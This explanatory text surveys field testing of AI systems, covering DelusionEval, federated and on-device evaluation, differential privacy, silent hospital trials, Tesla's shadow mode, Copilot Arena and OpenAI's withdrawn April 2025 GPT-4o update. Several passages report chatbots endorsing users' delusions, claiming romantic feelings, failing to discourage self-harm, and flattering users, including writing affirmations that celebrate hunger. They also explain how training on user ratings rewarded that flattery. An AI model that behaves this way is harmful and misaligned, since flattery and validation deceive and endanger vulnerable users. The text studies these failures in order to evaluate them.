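Some chat histories are too unusual to turn up among 38 students and too strange to invent convincingly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. An earlier paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), explains how people donated such conversations through a survey and a support organisation. The researchers reviewed every transcript by hand. Journalists had investigated some of the events and could confirm them. Such confirmation would be impossible with anonymous collections such as OpenAI's de-identified logs or WildChat.

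Moore and colleagues selected 589 passages, mostly of about 20 messages, and had newer models reply to each of the user's messages in turn. As in OpenAI's simulation, the user never reacted to the new replies. GPT-5.1 then checked each reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings for the user.

Delusional behaviour occurred in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement. The researchers had chosen passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a model whose output is partly random will not repeat every bad reply. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4's 15.6%.

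Longer histories made some failures more common. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But longer histories are also harder to share. For the short passages, software replaced names and other identifying details, and eight members of the team then looked for anything it had missed. They could not do this reliably for the longer histories and did not release them, so other researchers can repeat the main test but not the experiment with added messages.

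### When the judge needs to know the user

Whether a chatbot's reply is good can also depend on private facts about the user. The same advice to use spare cash to pay off a loan early may be sensible for someone with savings but could leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. Another model, o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular one. Professionals in health care and finance had invented the particular users and their profiles, which included details such as income and debt.

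Judged without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. A judge who knows nothing about the user can therefore be too lenient or too strict.

To test whether users could solve this problem by mentioning their circumstances, the researchers added up to five facts from the profile to the question. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would mention, partly because the two lists were much the same.

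Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. A model that reads about a person's debts and poor health might give a lower score to any advice, even good advice. The study is therefore stronger evidence that private facts change a judge's scores than that the lower scores are correct.

### Sending the test to the data

A developer can send the test to the machines that hold people's histories instead of collecting the histories. The survey of field testing includes an early version of this idea by Di Penta and colleagues, in which a tester sends a web service conditions to check. The service returns the results without giving the tester direct access to the data.

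Federated evaluation applies the same idea to many devices at once. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, describe a system that Apple used for features such as dictation and news recommendations:

1. **Store examples.** The device saves a sample of the user's interactions with a feature and, where possible, the right answer for each. It deletes old records automatically.
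2. **Pick a test.** When the device is idle, plugged in and on a connection without data charges, it downloads a list of available tests. It picks a suitable one at random and downloads the model or settings to try.
3. **Score the model.** The device runs the model on the stored examples and calculates a score, such as the share of errors.
4. **Return the score.** The device sends Apple the score but not the examples. Apple removes identifying details such as the IP address, and the user can see what the device has sent.
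5. **Combine the results.** One device has too few examples for a reliable score, so Apple combines results from many.

This is offline field testing, because the new model runs on the user's device but separately from the feature in use, so the user never sees its mistakes. Apple could therefore discard bad candidates before testing the rest on users in live experiments.

The sample included only devices whose owners had agreed to share data. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, as could the requirements for power and a suitable connection. People who rely on mobile data, for example, would seldom be included.

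Averages can hide users for whom a change makes things worse. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of a similar system at Google that looks for such cases when a model adapts to its user. This requires results from individual devices, and even a single score can reveal what a device contains. For example, if a test covers only messages about chemotherapy, any device that returns a score must contain such messages.

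### Apple's invented emails

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, an April 2025 post by Apple, describes a newer method for making laboratory test data more closely resemble the data on people's devices. Apple wanted realistic emails for improving features such as summaries, but did not want to collect its customers' messages.

Apple first creates a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, for example with a language model. One might read, "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Software turns each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its language, topic and length. Apple sends these embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.

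Each device computes embeddings for a few of the owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic email closest to them. It reports its choice with random noise added to protect the owner. Apple learns which synthetic emails the devices choose most often, but not which one a given device chose. It can use the popular ones to train or test its models. It can also write variations on them, such as replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

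These devices help Apple choose inputs for tests in its own laboratory, but they do not test a model themselves. The inputs can be only as varied as the emails Apple wrote, and a device has to pick the closest match even if none is very close. Even if each email is realistic, the set may lack the combinations that cause trouble in a real inbox, such as a landlord's message about an inspection next to a newsletter with a different date.

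### Hiding one person's answer in the noise

Apple's noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. If D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in one person's data, a procedure is ε-differentially private when, for every possible set of results S,

P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the person's data could not affect the result, so testers would learn nothing from that data.

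Randomised response is a simple way to do this. Suppose 10,000 phones each run one test of an assistant. Each phone reports the true result with probability 3/4 and the opposite result with probability 1/4. A phone on which the assistant failed is three times as likely to report a failure as a phone on which it passed, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

If p is the true share of failures, the share of phones that report one is

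r = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

The developer can estimate the true share of phones that had a failure, p, from the share that report one, r, using p = 2r − 1/2. If 3,500 of 10,000 phones report a failure, r is 35% and the estimate of p is 20%. A single report is weak evidence, because if the true share is 20%, a phone that reports a failure has only a 43% chance of having had one.

If the assistant fails on only 0.1% of phones, or ten of the 10,000, the expected number of reported failures is 2,505, compared with 2,500 if it never fails. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 43, so the developer cannot detect a difference of five. The developer would need about 5.9 million phones for an 80% chance of detecting this failure rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Without the noise, and with a reliable oracle, 3,000 phones would give a 95% chance of at least one failure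 report.

Asking each phone again does not solve the problem. If a phone adds fresh noise to the same answer ten times, the developer can average its reports and make a good guess at its true answer. The limit on what the reports reveal rises from a factor of 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is hardly any protection. A developer who wants to test continuously therefore has to limit how often each phone answers.

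Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it. This suits learning which topics are popular, but it is a serious drawback for a tester, because a fault that depends on one person's unusual data is as hard to see as the data itself.

Adding noise to the total instead of to each answer preserves much more information. With ε = 1 and a standard kind of noise, a count of ten failures would typically be off by only one or two. But some computer has to receive the true answers before the noise is added. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google does this for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech.

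If their owners have agreed to share data, phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server designed so that even Google cannot look inside. A language model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and the environment releases only the totals, with noise added. The phones release their data only for approved processing steps, and outsiders can inspect the code. This method gives better statistics than randomised response, but the transcripts leave the phone, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that the current hardware has known weaknesses.

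### Finding out why a test failed

Suppose a federated test shows that an assistant gives the wrong date in 2% of email summaries. The developer knows how common the problem is but not what causes it. Someone reading a donated inbox might notice within minutes that the wrong date came from a newsletter. With only the scores, the developer would have to guess that the date came from another email and send out another test to check.

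Google's system makes such guesses easier to check, because developers can change the question they ask the language model about the transcripts. For example, they could ask how often bad summaries come from recordings with several speakers. But they still have to think of the question, whereas a person reading a transcript can notice something unexpected.

Donated chat histories expose the donor's conversations to the researchers and usually include messages from other people, who may not have agreed to share them. They are also weak evidence of how common a problem is. For example, the 18 people in *DelusionEval* came to the researchers' attention because something had gone badly wrong.

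A developer could use scores from on-device tests to estimate how often a failure occurs, and donated data to investigate it. When a test fails, the phone could show its owner the emails involved and offer to send them to the developer. People with the most sensitive emails would probably decline, so some causes would remain hidden, but the estimated failure rate would not depend on who accepted.

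### Who knows the right answer on a private phone

A device can return a meaningful score only if it has an oracle, which is a way to check whether an output is correct. This is easy for a feature that suggests apps, because the phone can record which app the user opens next. For news recommendations, Apple treated a tap on a headline as a sign of a good choice. Even a convenient oracle like this may not measure what the developer cares about. In one trial, changing the settings reduced the prediction error by 86% on the devices' stored data, but people opened only about 2% more articles a day in a live experiment.

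Dictation is harder to judge. A user's corrections might seem to provide the right answers, but they cover only the mistakes that the user noticed and bothered to fix. Paulik and colleagues instead estimated the error rate from a separate model's confidence in each word:

estimated error rate = 100 × (1 − average confidence) + ρ

Here ρ is a correction for words that the system left out, since it cannot assign a confidence to a missing word.

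On 3,654 requests that people had transcribed, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the actual rate was 12.0%. On users' devices, the estimate settled at about 13%. Apple traced the difference to its laboratory recordings, which excluded those containing only background noise. Nobody could check the estimate against the recordings on the devices. To measure how much personalisation improved the final transcripts, Apple still had people listen to several thousand anonymised recordings from its servers.

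A chatbot's answers are even harder to judge, because a model can be confident and wrong, and a question may have many good answers. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a grader model inside the protected server could assess Recorder's summaries. Developers could first test the grader on donated recordings, but they could not examine the private ones to see whether it made different mistakes there. The phone's owner can compare a summary with the original conversation, but may not want to take the time. Paulik and colleagues point out that user ratings depend on people's goodwill and that different people may judge the same result differently.

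## Running a model silently beside normal work: hospital trials and Tesla's cars

In some kinds of work, the right answer becomes known without anyone rating the AI system's output. A hospital eventually learns whether a child needed surgery, and a driver either changes lanes or stays put. A developer can therefore run a system on live inputs, hide its outputs from the people doing the work, and later compare them with what happened. Medical researchers usually call this a silent trial, although McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also list names such as "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation", and engineers call it shadow mode.

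This is offline field testing, but of a whole decision instead of the single methods that Invite tested.

### A kidney model that failed on new images

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Many cases clear up on their own, but some children need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radioactive tracers and catheters. The researchers, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, hoped that a prediction from an early scan would spare some children these tests and get others to surgery sooner.

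The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and set aside a random fifth to test the model. Then, from August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate team ran the model on the scans from each visit. The doctors did not see the predictions.

The table below gives the results. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys (those that led to surgery) that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

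| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 scans. The researchers suspected several causes. The children were younger than before, averaging 35 weeks rather than 61, and right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones rather than 36%. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

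The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same processing steps did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.85. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the model had probably learned to depend on traces of the compression that a doctor would not notice. Like the folder names ending in a space that crashed an Eclipse plugin, the difference was easy to reproduce once somebody knew it mattered.

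A clinic would probably have soon noticed a model that flags every child. Silent trials are more valuable for catching subtler faults, such as one that affects a single brand of ultrasound machine. The 0.85 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the repair by trying several changes on the same scans. The second silent trial is a better test because it used 711 new scans.

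The rates in that trial imply that the model flagged about 366 scans, of which about 73 were of obstructed kidneys. Only about two of the roughly 345 unflagged scans were of obstructed kidneys. The model would therefore be more useful for reassuring families than for deciding whom to operate on. However, the 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children, and the finding that the model missed no cases among girls rests on only six scans.

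The oracle, which was whether the child had surgery, is also imperfect. As Kwong and colleagues acknowledge, surgery depends on the surgeon's judgment, the family's wishes and current guidelines as well as the kidney. A child who had an operation after the researchers stopped collecting data would count as not having needed one.

Hiding the predictions at least kept them from influencing this oracle. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of what can happen when doctors see the predictions. If a model correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent the deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm. A successful model can then appear to be getting worse, and its developers may retrain it when they should leave it alone.

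### Differences between trials and between hospitals

Researchers do not agree on how to run a silent trial, and there are no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found huge variation in methods and measures. Some trials reported statistics that were no use to clinicians, while others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in the clinic. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, would like silent trials to become mandatory. McCradden also co-wrote the kidney study and leads a project to develop guidelines for such trials, so this is an advocate's view, though the kidney study supports it.

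El Arab and colleagues searched for studies of medical AI after its development, and only 18 of the 628 they screened met their criteria. In one of the 18, Schinkel and colleagues ran a model in real time without showing its outputs to clinicians, and its performance remained stable even as clinical conditions changed.

The evidence on differences between hospitals comes mostly from studies other than silent trials. Zech and colleagues found that a model performed worse at other hospital systems, and that some of its apparent skill may have come from recognising which hospital an image was from. A model can score well this way because a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Rohren and colleagues linked false alarms to the manufacturer of the scanner. A silent trial at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about how a model will perform at another, and the kidney model's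 failure suggests that the trial's results may not hold even at the same hospital if someone changes how the images are saved.

Ethics committees generally treat silent trials as low-risk. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, they typically qualify for a faster review, but the committee must determine whether the system is legally a medical device. Researchers may also be able to do without patients' consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* lists five conditions in US rules for waiving it:

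- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- It would not be practicable without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable information, it would not be practicable without that either.
- The waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

A silent trial can often meet the first condition because nobody acts on the output. Meeting the third takes more justification because researchers have to link each prediction to the patient's later outcome, but they can often do this with a code instead of a name.

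Even a well-run silent trial cannot show whether the system would improve care, because doctors never react to it. In actual use, they might ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance improved radiologists' average performance but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step before randomised trials, which can measure the effect on patients. Silent trials of AI assistants have the same limit, which is why some developers run experiments in which users see the system's outputs.

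### What Tesla has said and what outsiders know

Tesla says it has used the same design on a far larger scale, but there is much less public evidence. In 2016, Vice reported that Tesla had announced its new cars would run self-driving software in shadow mode, comparing each of the driver's decisions with what the computer would have done.

Tesla gave more detail in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles covering the year to December 2017, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length. Tesla described features that "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. It said this let it safely compare the features with Autopilot, its existing driver assistance system, and with how people drive. It also said it had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year.

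A later account suggests that shadow mode was partly for collecting training data. According to 42how, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, said in 2021 that the company had developed 221 triggers to gather useful data from its cars. Some of these triggers were unrelated to the driver's behaviour.

Outsiders have confirmed only parts of this. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* (2017) reports that a hacker known as verygreen extracted data from a Tesla and found that its software seemed able to recognise construction zones. Several owners had also noticed their cars uploading much more data. Electrek's *Tesla’s fleet has accumulated over 1.2 billion miles on Autopilot* reports an MIT team's estimate that including shadow mode more than doubled the total mileage.

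These findings suggest that the cars ran recognition software in the background and sent data to Tesla. They do not show how often the software disagreed with drivers, or which was right when they disagreed. California did not require Tesla to publish this information. The state's DMV explained in about 2020 that companies did not have to report testing below SAE Level 3, the lowest level at which the car does all the driving for at least part of the journey.

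The driver is also a worse oracle than the surgeon. People speed, brake late and miss things, so a disagreement may be the driver's fault. Often both choices are fine, for example when the driver overtakes a slow lorry and the software would have stayed behind it. Agreement is also weak evidence, because both may be making the same mistake. Some formal driving tests excuse shared mistakes. For example, one version of the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores driving software on recorded traffic, does not penalise the software for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke.

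### Errors that never build up

The main limit of shadow mode is that the software's actions are discarded, so they never change its next input. A better oracle would not remove this limit. Suppose a car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, and the software's steering would move it 5 centimetres too far to the right every second. In shadow mode, a human driver keeps the car in the middle, so the test records the same 5-centimetre error each second. If the software were driving and did not correct itself, the car would reach the line after 16 seconds.

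The software might well notice the drift and correct it. A silent test cannot show this, because the car never drifts.

Engineers call a test open-loop if it only scores the system's predictions, and closed-loop if the system's actions take effect. The difference between the two can be very large. Let ε be the chance that the software makes a serious mistake in any one second while a human keeps the car in ordinary situations. Over a drive of T seconds, an open-loop test will record εT bad seconds on average. If the software drives, and never recovers after its first mistake, the expected number is

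T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ] / ε

With ε = 0.001 and a ten-minute drive, this comes to about 149 bad seconds, compared with 0.6 in the open-loop test. If the software always recovered within a second, the closed-loop figure would also be about 0.6. The open-loop test gives 0.6 in both cases.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in practice, using published results for driving systems that other researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, in which the software drives 220 short routes in a simulator and other cars react to it.

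The simplest open-loop measure, and the closest to what Tesla described, is the distance between the path the software plans and the one the human took. Across seven systems, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with higher scores. The correlation was not statistically significant, but seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

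NAVSIM did much better. It checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. For the eight systems with complete results, its rank correlation with the closed-loop test was 0.90, and it put 25 of the 28 pairs in the same order. So an open-loop test can compare systems well if it checks the right things.

Two of the three mismatches involved SafeDrive, which had the best scores on all the main safety measures. It came third in NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues blame its caution. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds takes about 2% off the progress score, but on a longer route the car may miss a green light and fall behind schedule while it waits. In Bench2Drive, each penalty for slow driving multiplies the route's score by 0.7. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

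Other drivers' reactions matter as well. In NAVSIM, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the software plans. If the software plans to cut in front of another car, that car may pass safely, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. Shadow mode on a real road has the same problem, because the other drivers are responding to the human driver.

The study is limited because it compares only eight systems, the same system's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs, and the closed-loop test is itself a simulation. But *DriveE2E* (2025) also found a mismatch. The system with the smallest open-loop error was not the best at driving in simulation, although the one with the largest error was the worst.

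When Tesla sought European approval for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, it relied on closed-loop evidence. Tesla's *Article 39* compares collision rates when the software was driving under the owner's supervision with rates when people drove Teslas themselves. It reports 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven cars with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day, all of which may affect when owners switch the software on. Drivers could also take over, so the figures measure the software and the driver together.

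Shadow mode avoids the first problem because the software and the driver respond to the same road conditions at the same moment. But testers can measure the consequences of only the driver's choice. Closed-loop testing lets them measure the consequences of the software's choices too, but it exposes everyone else on the road to those consequences.

### An agent whose question nobody answers

The kidney model was well suited to a silent trial because its prediction could not change the scan. An AI agent is more like the car. Suppose an agent runs silently beside an employee who handles refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent proposes asking for a photograph, but the employee sends a replacement straight away. The agent's second action would have depended on the photograph, which nobody asked the customer to send.

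The tester could stop there and judge only the first action, or let the agent continue from whatever the employee did, as the driving software does each time the human recentres the car. Continuing gives the tester more actions to judge, but each one responds to a situation produced by the employee's decisions. Simulated tools, like those OpenAI used to replay programming tasks, can let the agent continue from its own first action, but then a model generates the customer's reply.

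Suppose 98% of the agent's proposals are acceptable when it always continues from the employee's work. If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the agent would complete only about 67% of tasks on its own (0.98²⁰). If it usually noticed and fixed its mistakes, it could complete nearly all of them. The silent trial can't show which of these would happen. The driving studies are only indirect evidence about language-model agents, which can sometimes go back and check their work in ways a moving car cannot, but a silent trial of either would not show how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

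The employee's decisions are also an imperfect oracle for judging the agent. Asking for a photograph may be as good as sending a new kettle, or better if the company has had many false claims. A tester who counts every difference from the employee's decision as an error would reward the agent for copying the employee's habits.

### When the silent system may be right

A silent model will sometimes flag a danger that the people doing the work have missed, such as a probable brain haemorrhage on a scan that the radiologist has passed as normal. The researchers must then choose between keeping the model's output hidden, as the trial requires, and alerting clinicians to protect the patient. An ethics committee may have waived consent because the trial posed minimal risk and would not harm anyone's welfare, but both conditions become doubtful if someone sees the warning and does nothing.

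The strength of the duty to act depends partly on the model's reliability. In the first kidney trial, passing on every flag would have alarmed all the families, although 105 of the 150 children did not have surgery. Even in the second trial, about four out of five flags were for kidneys that were not operated on. A flag from such a model is a reason for a doctor to look again, but it is not enough to justify an operation.

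Medical studies without AI already have procedures for this. In *Understanding and optimizing brain health in HIV now*, a protocol for a long-term study of people with HIV, the consent form states that the participant's physician will receive any medically important results. The researchers also listed "red flags" in the questionnaires that could mean a participant was in serious distress. A silent trial could similarly specify which findings are urgent and have a doctor outside the treating team review them the same day.

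Such a rule makes the trial's results harder to interpret, because once the doctor intervenes, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The researchers can report these cases separately, but they should not drop them, since they are likely to include the most serious ones. The researchers could instead store the predictions unread until the trial ends. Nobody would then knowingly ignore a warning, but the patient would be no better off, and the researchers would still have chosen not to look at the predictions.

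If a car's software in shadow mode detects a pedestrian whom the driver has not seen, there is no time for a reviewer to help, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the car should sound an alarm or brake. The more often the car intervenes, the less silent the test becomes, and false alarms could distract drivers or cause a crash.

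## Users as judges in live comparisons: Copilot Arena and the GPT-4o update

Developers can find out how people respond to a system's output by giving users different outputs at random and comparing what they choose or do next. In an A/B test, one group gets version A and another gets version B. In a paired comparison, the same person sees both versions and picks one. Both methods are forms of online field testing in which users supply the inputs, the environment and the judgments.

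Random assignment matters because people who choose a version for themselves may differ from those who don't. If enthusiasts all switched to the new version, its ratings might be higher only because enthusiasts give higher ratings.

A user's choice shows only which of two outputs that user preferred, whereas an ordinary test case has a fixed expected answer. The preferred output may still be wrong, and another user might have picked the other one. But the method works where nobody could have written down the right answer beforehand, such as for code a user is still writing.

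### Two completions in the programmer's own file

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer pauses for half a second, the extension gets completions from two models and shows them one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and either counts as a vote for the model that wrote the inserted code. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing. The order is random, and the extension waits for the slower model so that speed doesn't affect the choice.

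In three months, the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 400 suggestions. A later article, AIhub's *Copilot Arena* (2025), gives 25,000 votes but only a little over 100,000 completions, so the two sources' figures probably measure different things. By either count, most completions received no vote. Programmers who ignored a pair may have disliked both completions or already known what they wanted to type.

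The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If one model has a strength of 0.5 and another 0, the first should win 62% of their comparisons. These strengths make it possible to rank two models that users have seldom compared directly, because users have compared each with other models.

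Users chose the upper completion 86% of the time. Random placement keeps this bias from favouring any one model, but the bias still makes real differences between models harder to detect. Suppose users took the upper completion without comparing in 72% of votes and judged on merit in the other 28%, which would produce the 86%. A model that won 60% of the genuine comparisons would then win only 53% of all votes. A tester would need about 2,500 votes, instead of about 200, to tell that the two models were not equal. Copilot Arena had an average of about 260 votes for each pair of models. The real situation was probably better, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the upper completion, which suggests they usually read it.

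### Why the ranking differed from benchmarks

DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now out of date, ranked highest in Copilot Arena. The ranking barely correlated with those from three standard benchmarks (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). It correlated more strongly, at 0.62, with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each comparison included at most ten models, so these figures rule out close agreement with the benchmarks but not moderate agreement.

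Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the code people were working on. The benchmarks consist mostly of short Python exercises with English instructions, and many resemble programming competition problems. Copilot Arena's users wrote in 103 programming languages and 24 human languages, and only 18% of their work was algorithm design. The median file had about 1,600 characters, but some had more than 18,000. Most requests were for code in the middle of a file, so the completion also had to fit what came after it.

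To see which of these features mattered, the researchers split the votes by feature and counted how often one model's win rate against another changed by more than 16.6 percentage points. It changed that much for 31% of model pairs between algorithm problems and code for websites and their servers, 18% between short and long files, 16% between code at the end of a file and code in the middle, and 7% between Python and other programming languages.

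The kind of task therefore seems to matter most. The result for file length is less certain because it compares only the longest and shortest fifths of files, which leaves about 50 votes per pair in each group. Two groups of that size would differ by 16.6 points about one time in ten by chance.

### What programmers agreed to send

Users received free access to the models instead of payment, and Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board approved the study. The extension sent the code in the user's current file to the researchers' servers and on to the companies that ran the models. Users could not switch this off, and because completions appeared automatically, the extension sent code whenever the user paused typing.

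By default, the researchers stored users' code for research, but users could limit this to debugging or turn off logging altogether. Only users who had created an account could have their data deleted later. The researchers advised people with sensitive code to opt out of data collection, but opting out did not stop the code from going to the model companies. A file may also belong to an employer or include a colleague's work, and those people had not installed the tool.

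According to AIhub, developers also used Copilot Arena to evaluate two models before their release. Unlike most people in an A/B test, the users knew that they were comparing models.

### From votes to fixed tests

The extension could also edit existing code. The user highlighted a passage, typed an instruction and chose between two edits shown side by side. LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Code Editing Leaderboard and Insights* reports that the median instruction had 34 characters and that users tended to prefer shorter responses.

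Every new model needs thousands of votes like these, so *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned edits from the field into ordinary test cases. The researchers started with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted, kept those in Python and JavaScript, and removed near-duplicates, trivial changes and matters of style. Five experienced programmers then wrote tests for the rest where they could, and discarded requests that were still ambiguous even with the highlighted code and cursor position. This left 109 problems, which the researchers translated to make 540 in five human languages.

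The result is ex vivo testing with a fixed oracle. It keeps users' messy instructions, such as a pasted error message with no explanation, or "do not use R style, use python style". But only about 4% of the accepted edits became problems, and the selection removed many cases where only the user could have judged which edit was better.

The best of the 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the problems. It was still first on a leaderboard that Chi, Chen and Shar (2025) published for the benchmark, ahead of its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 59.8%. The version of the benchmark that Chi, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented at a conference had 545 problems, and three models scored above 60% on it. The leaderboard has no models from 2026, so current models can probably do better.

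*SAFEdit* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score, 68.6%, using one agent to plan the edit, another to write it and a third to run the tests. This score is not comparable with the others, because the agents saw which tests had failed and could revise up to three times. They solved about 51% on their first attempt. The study also excluded 40 problems because of faulty tests, missing software or results that varied from run to run, so a fixed oracle can be wrong too.

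*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other people would have made the same choices as the original users. A majority of annotators agreed with the user on 25 of 30 pairs of completions but only 20 of 30 pairs of edits. Coin flips would match the user on at least 20 of 30 pairs about one time in 20. The users may have known something about their project that the annotators didn't, or may have chosen carelessly, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. AI judges weren't good substitutes for users either, since the best of the 13 tested matched users' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing would.

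### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on users' approval for a much larger decision, whether to release an update to GPT-4o. This was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. In the A/B tests, OpenAI examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

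Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their instructions did not specifically mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The update then lasted less than a week:

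- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27.** After two days of monitoring, it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- **Monday, April 28.** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

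Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The fault was hard to catch because the training had worked as intended and produced a model that users rated highly. When Anthropic's servers sent requests to the wrong place, by contrast, something had plainly broken.

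### How a thumbs-up can reward the fault

OpenAI used user ratings in training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply says they could lose the money, while a flattering one praises their courage. If 60% of raters approve of the candid reply and 70% approve of the flattering one, training on these ratings will make the model more flattering. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will then also favour the new model. By the formula used earlier for comparing failure rates, about 350 ratings of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. A million ratings would make the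 developer more certain that people prefer the flattering model, but would not show that it gives worse advice.

A thumbs-down is more informative. OpenAI says it usually means that something went wrong, which is plausible because people seldom complain about an answer that served them well. But a lack of complaints isn't evidence that nothing went wrong.

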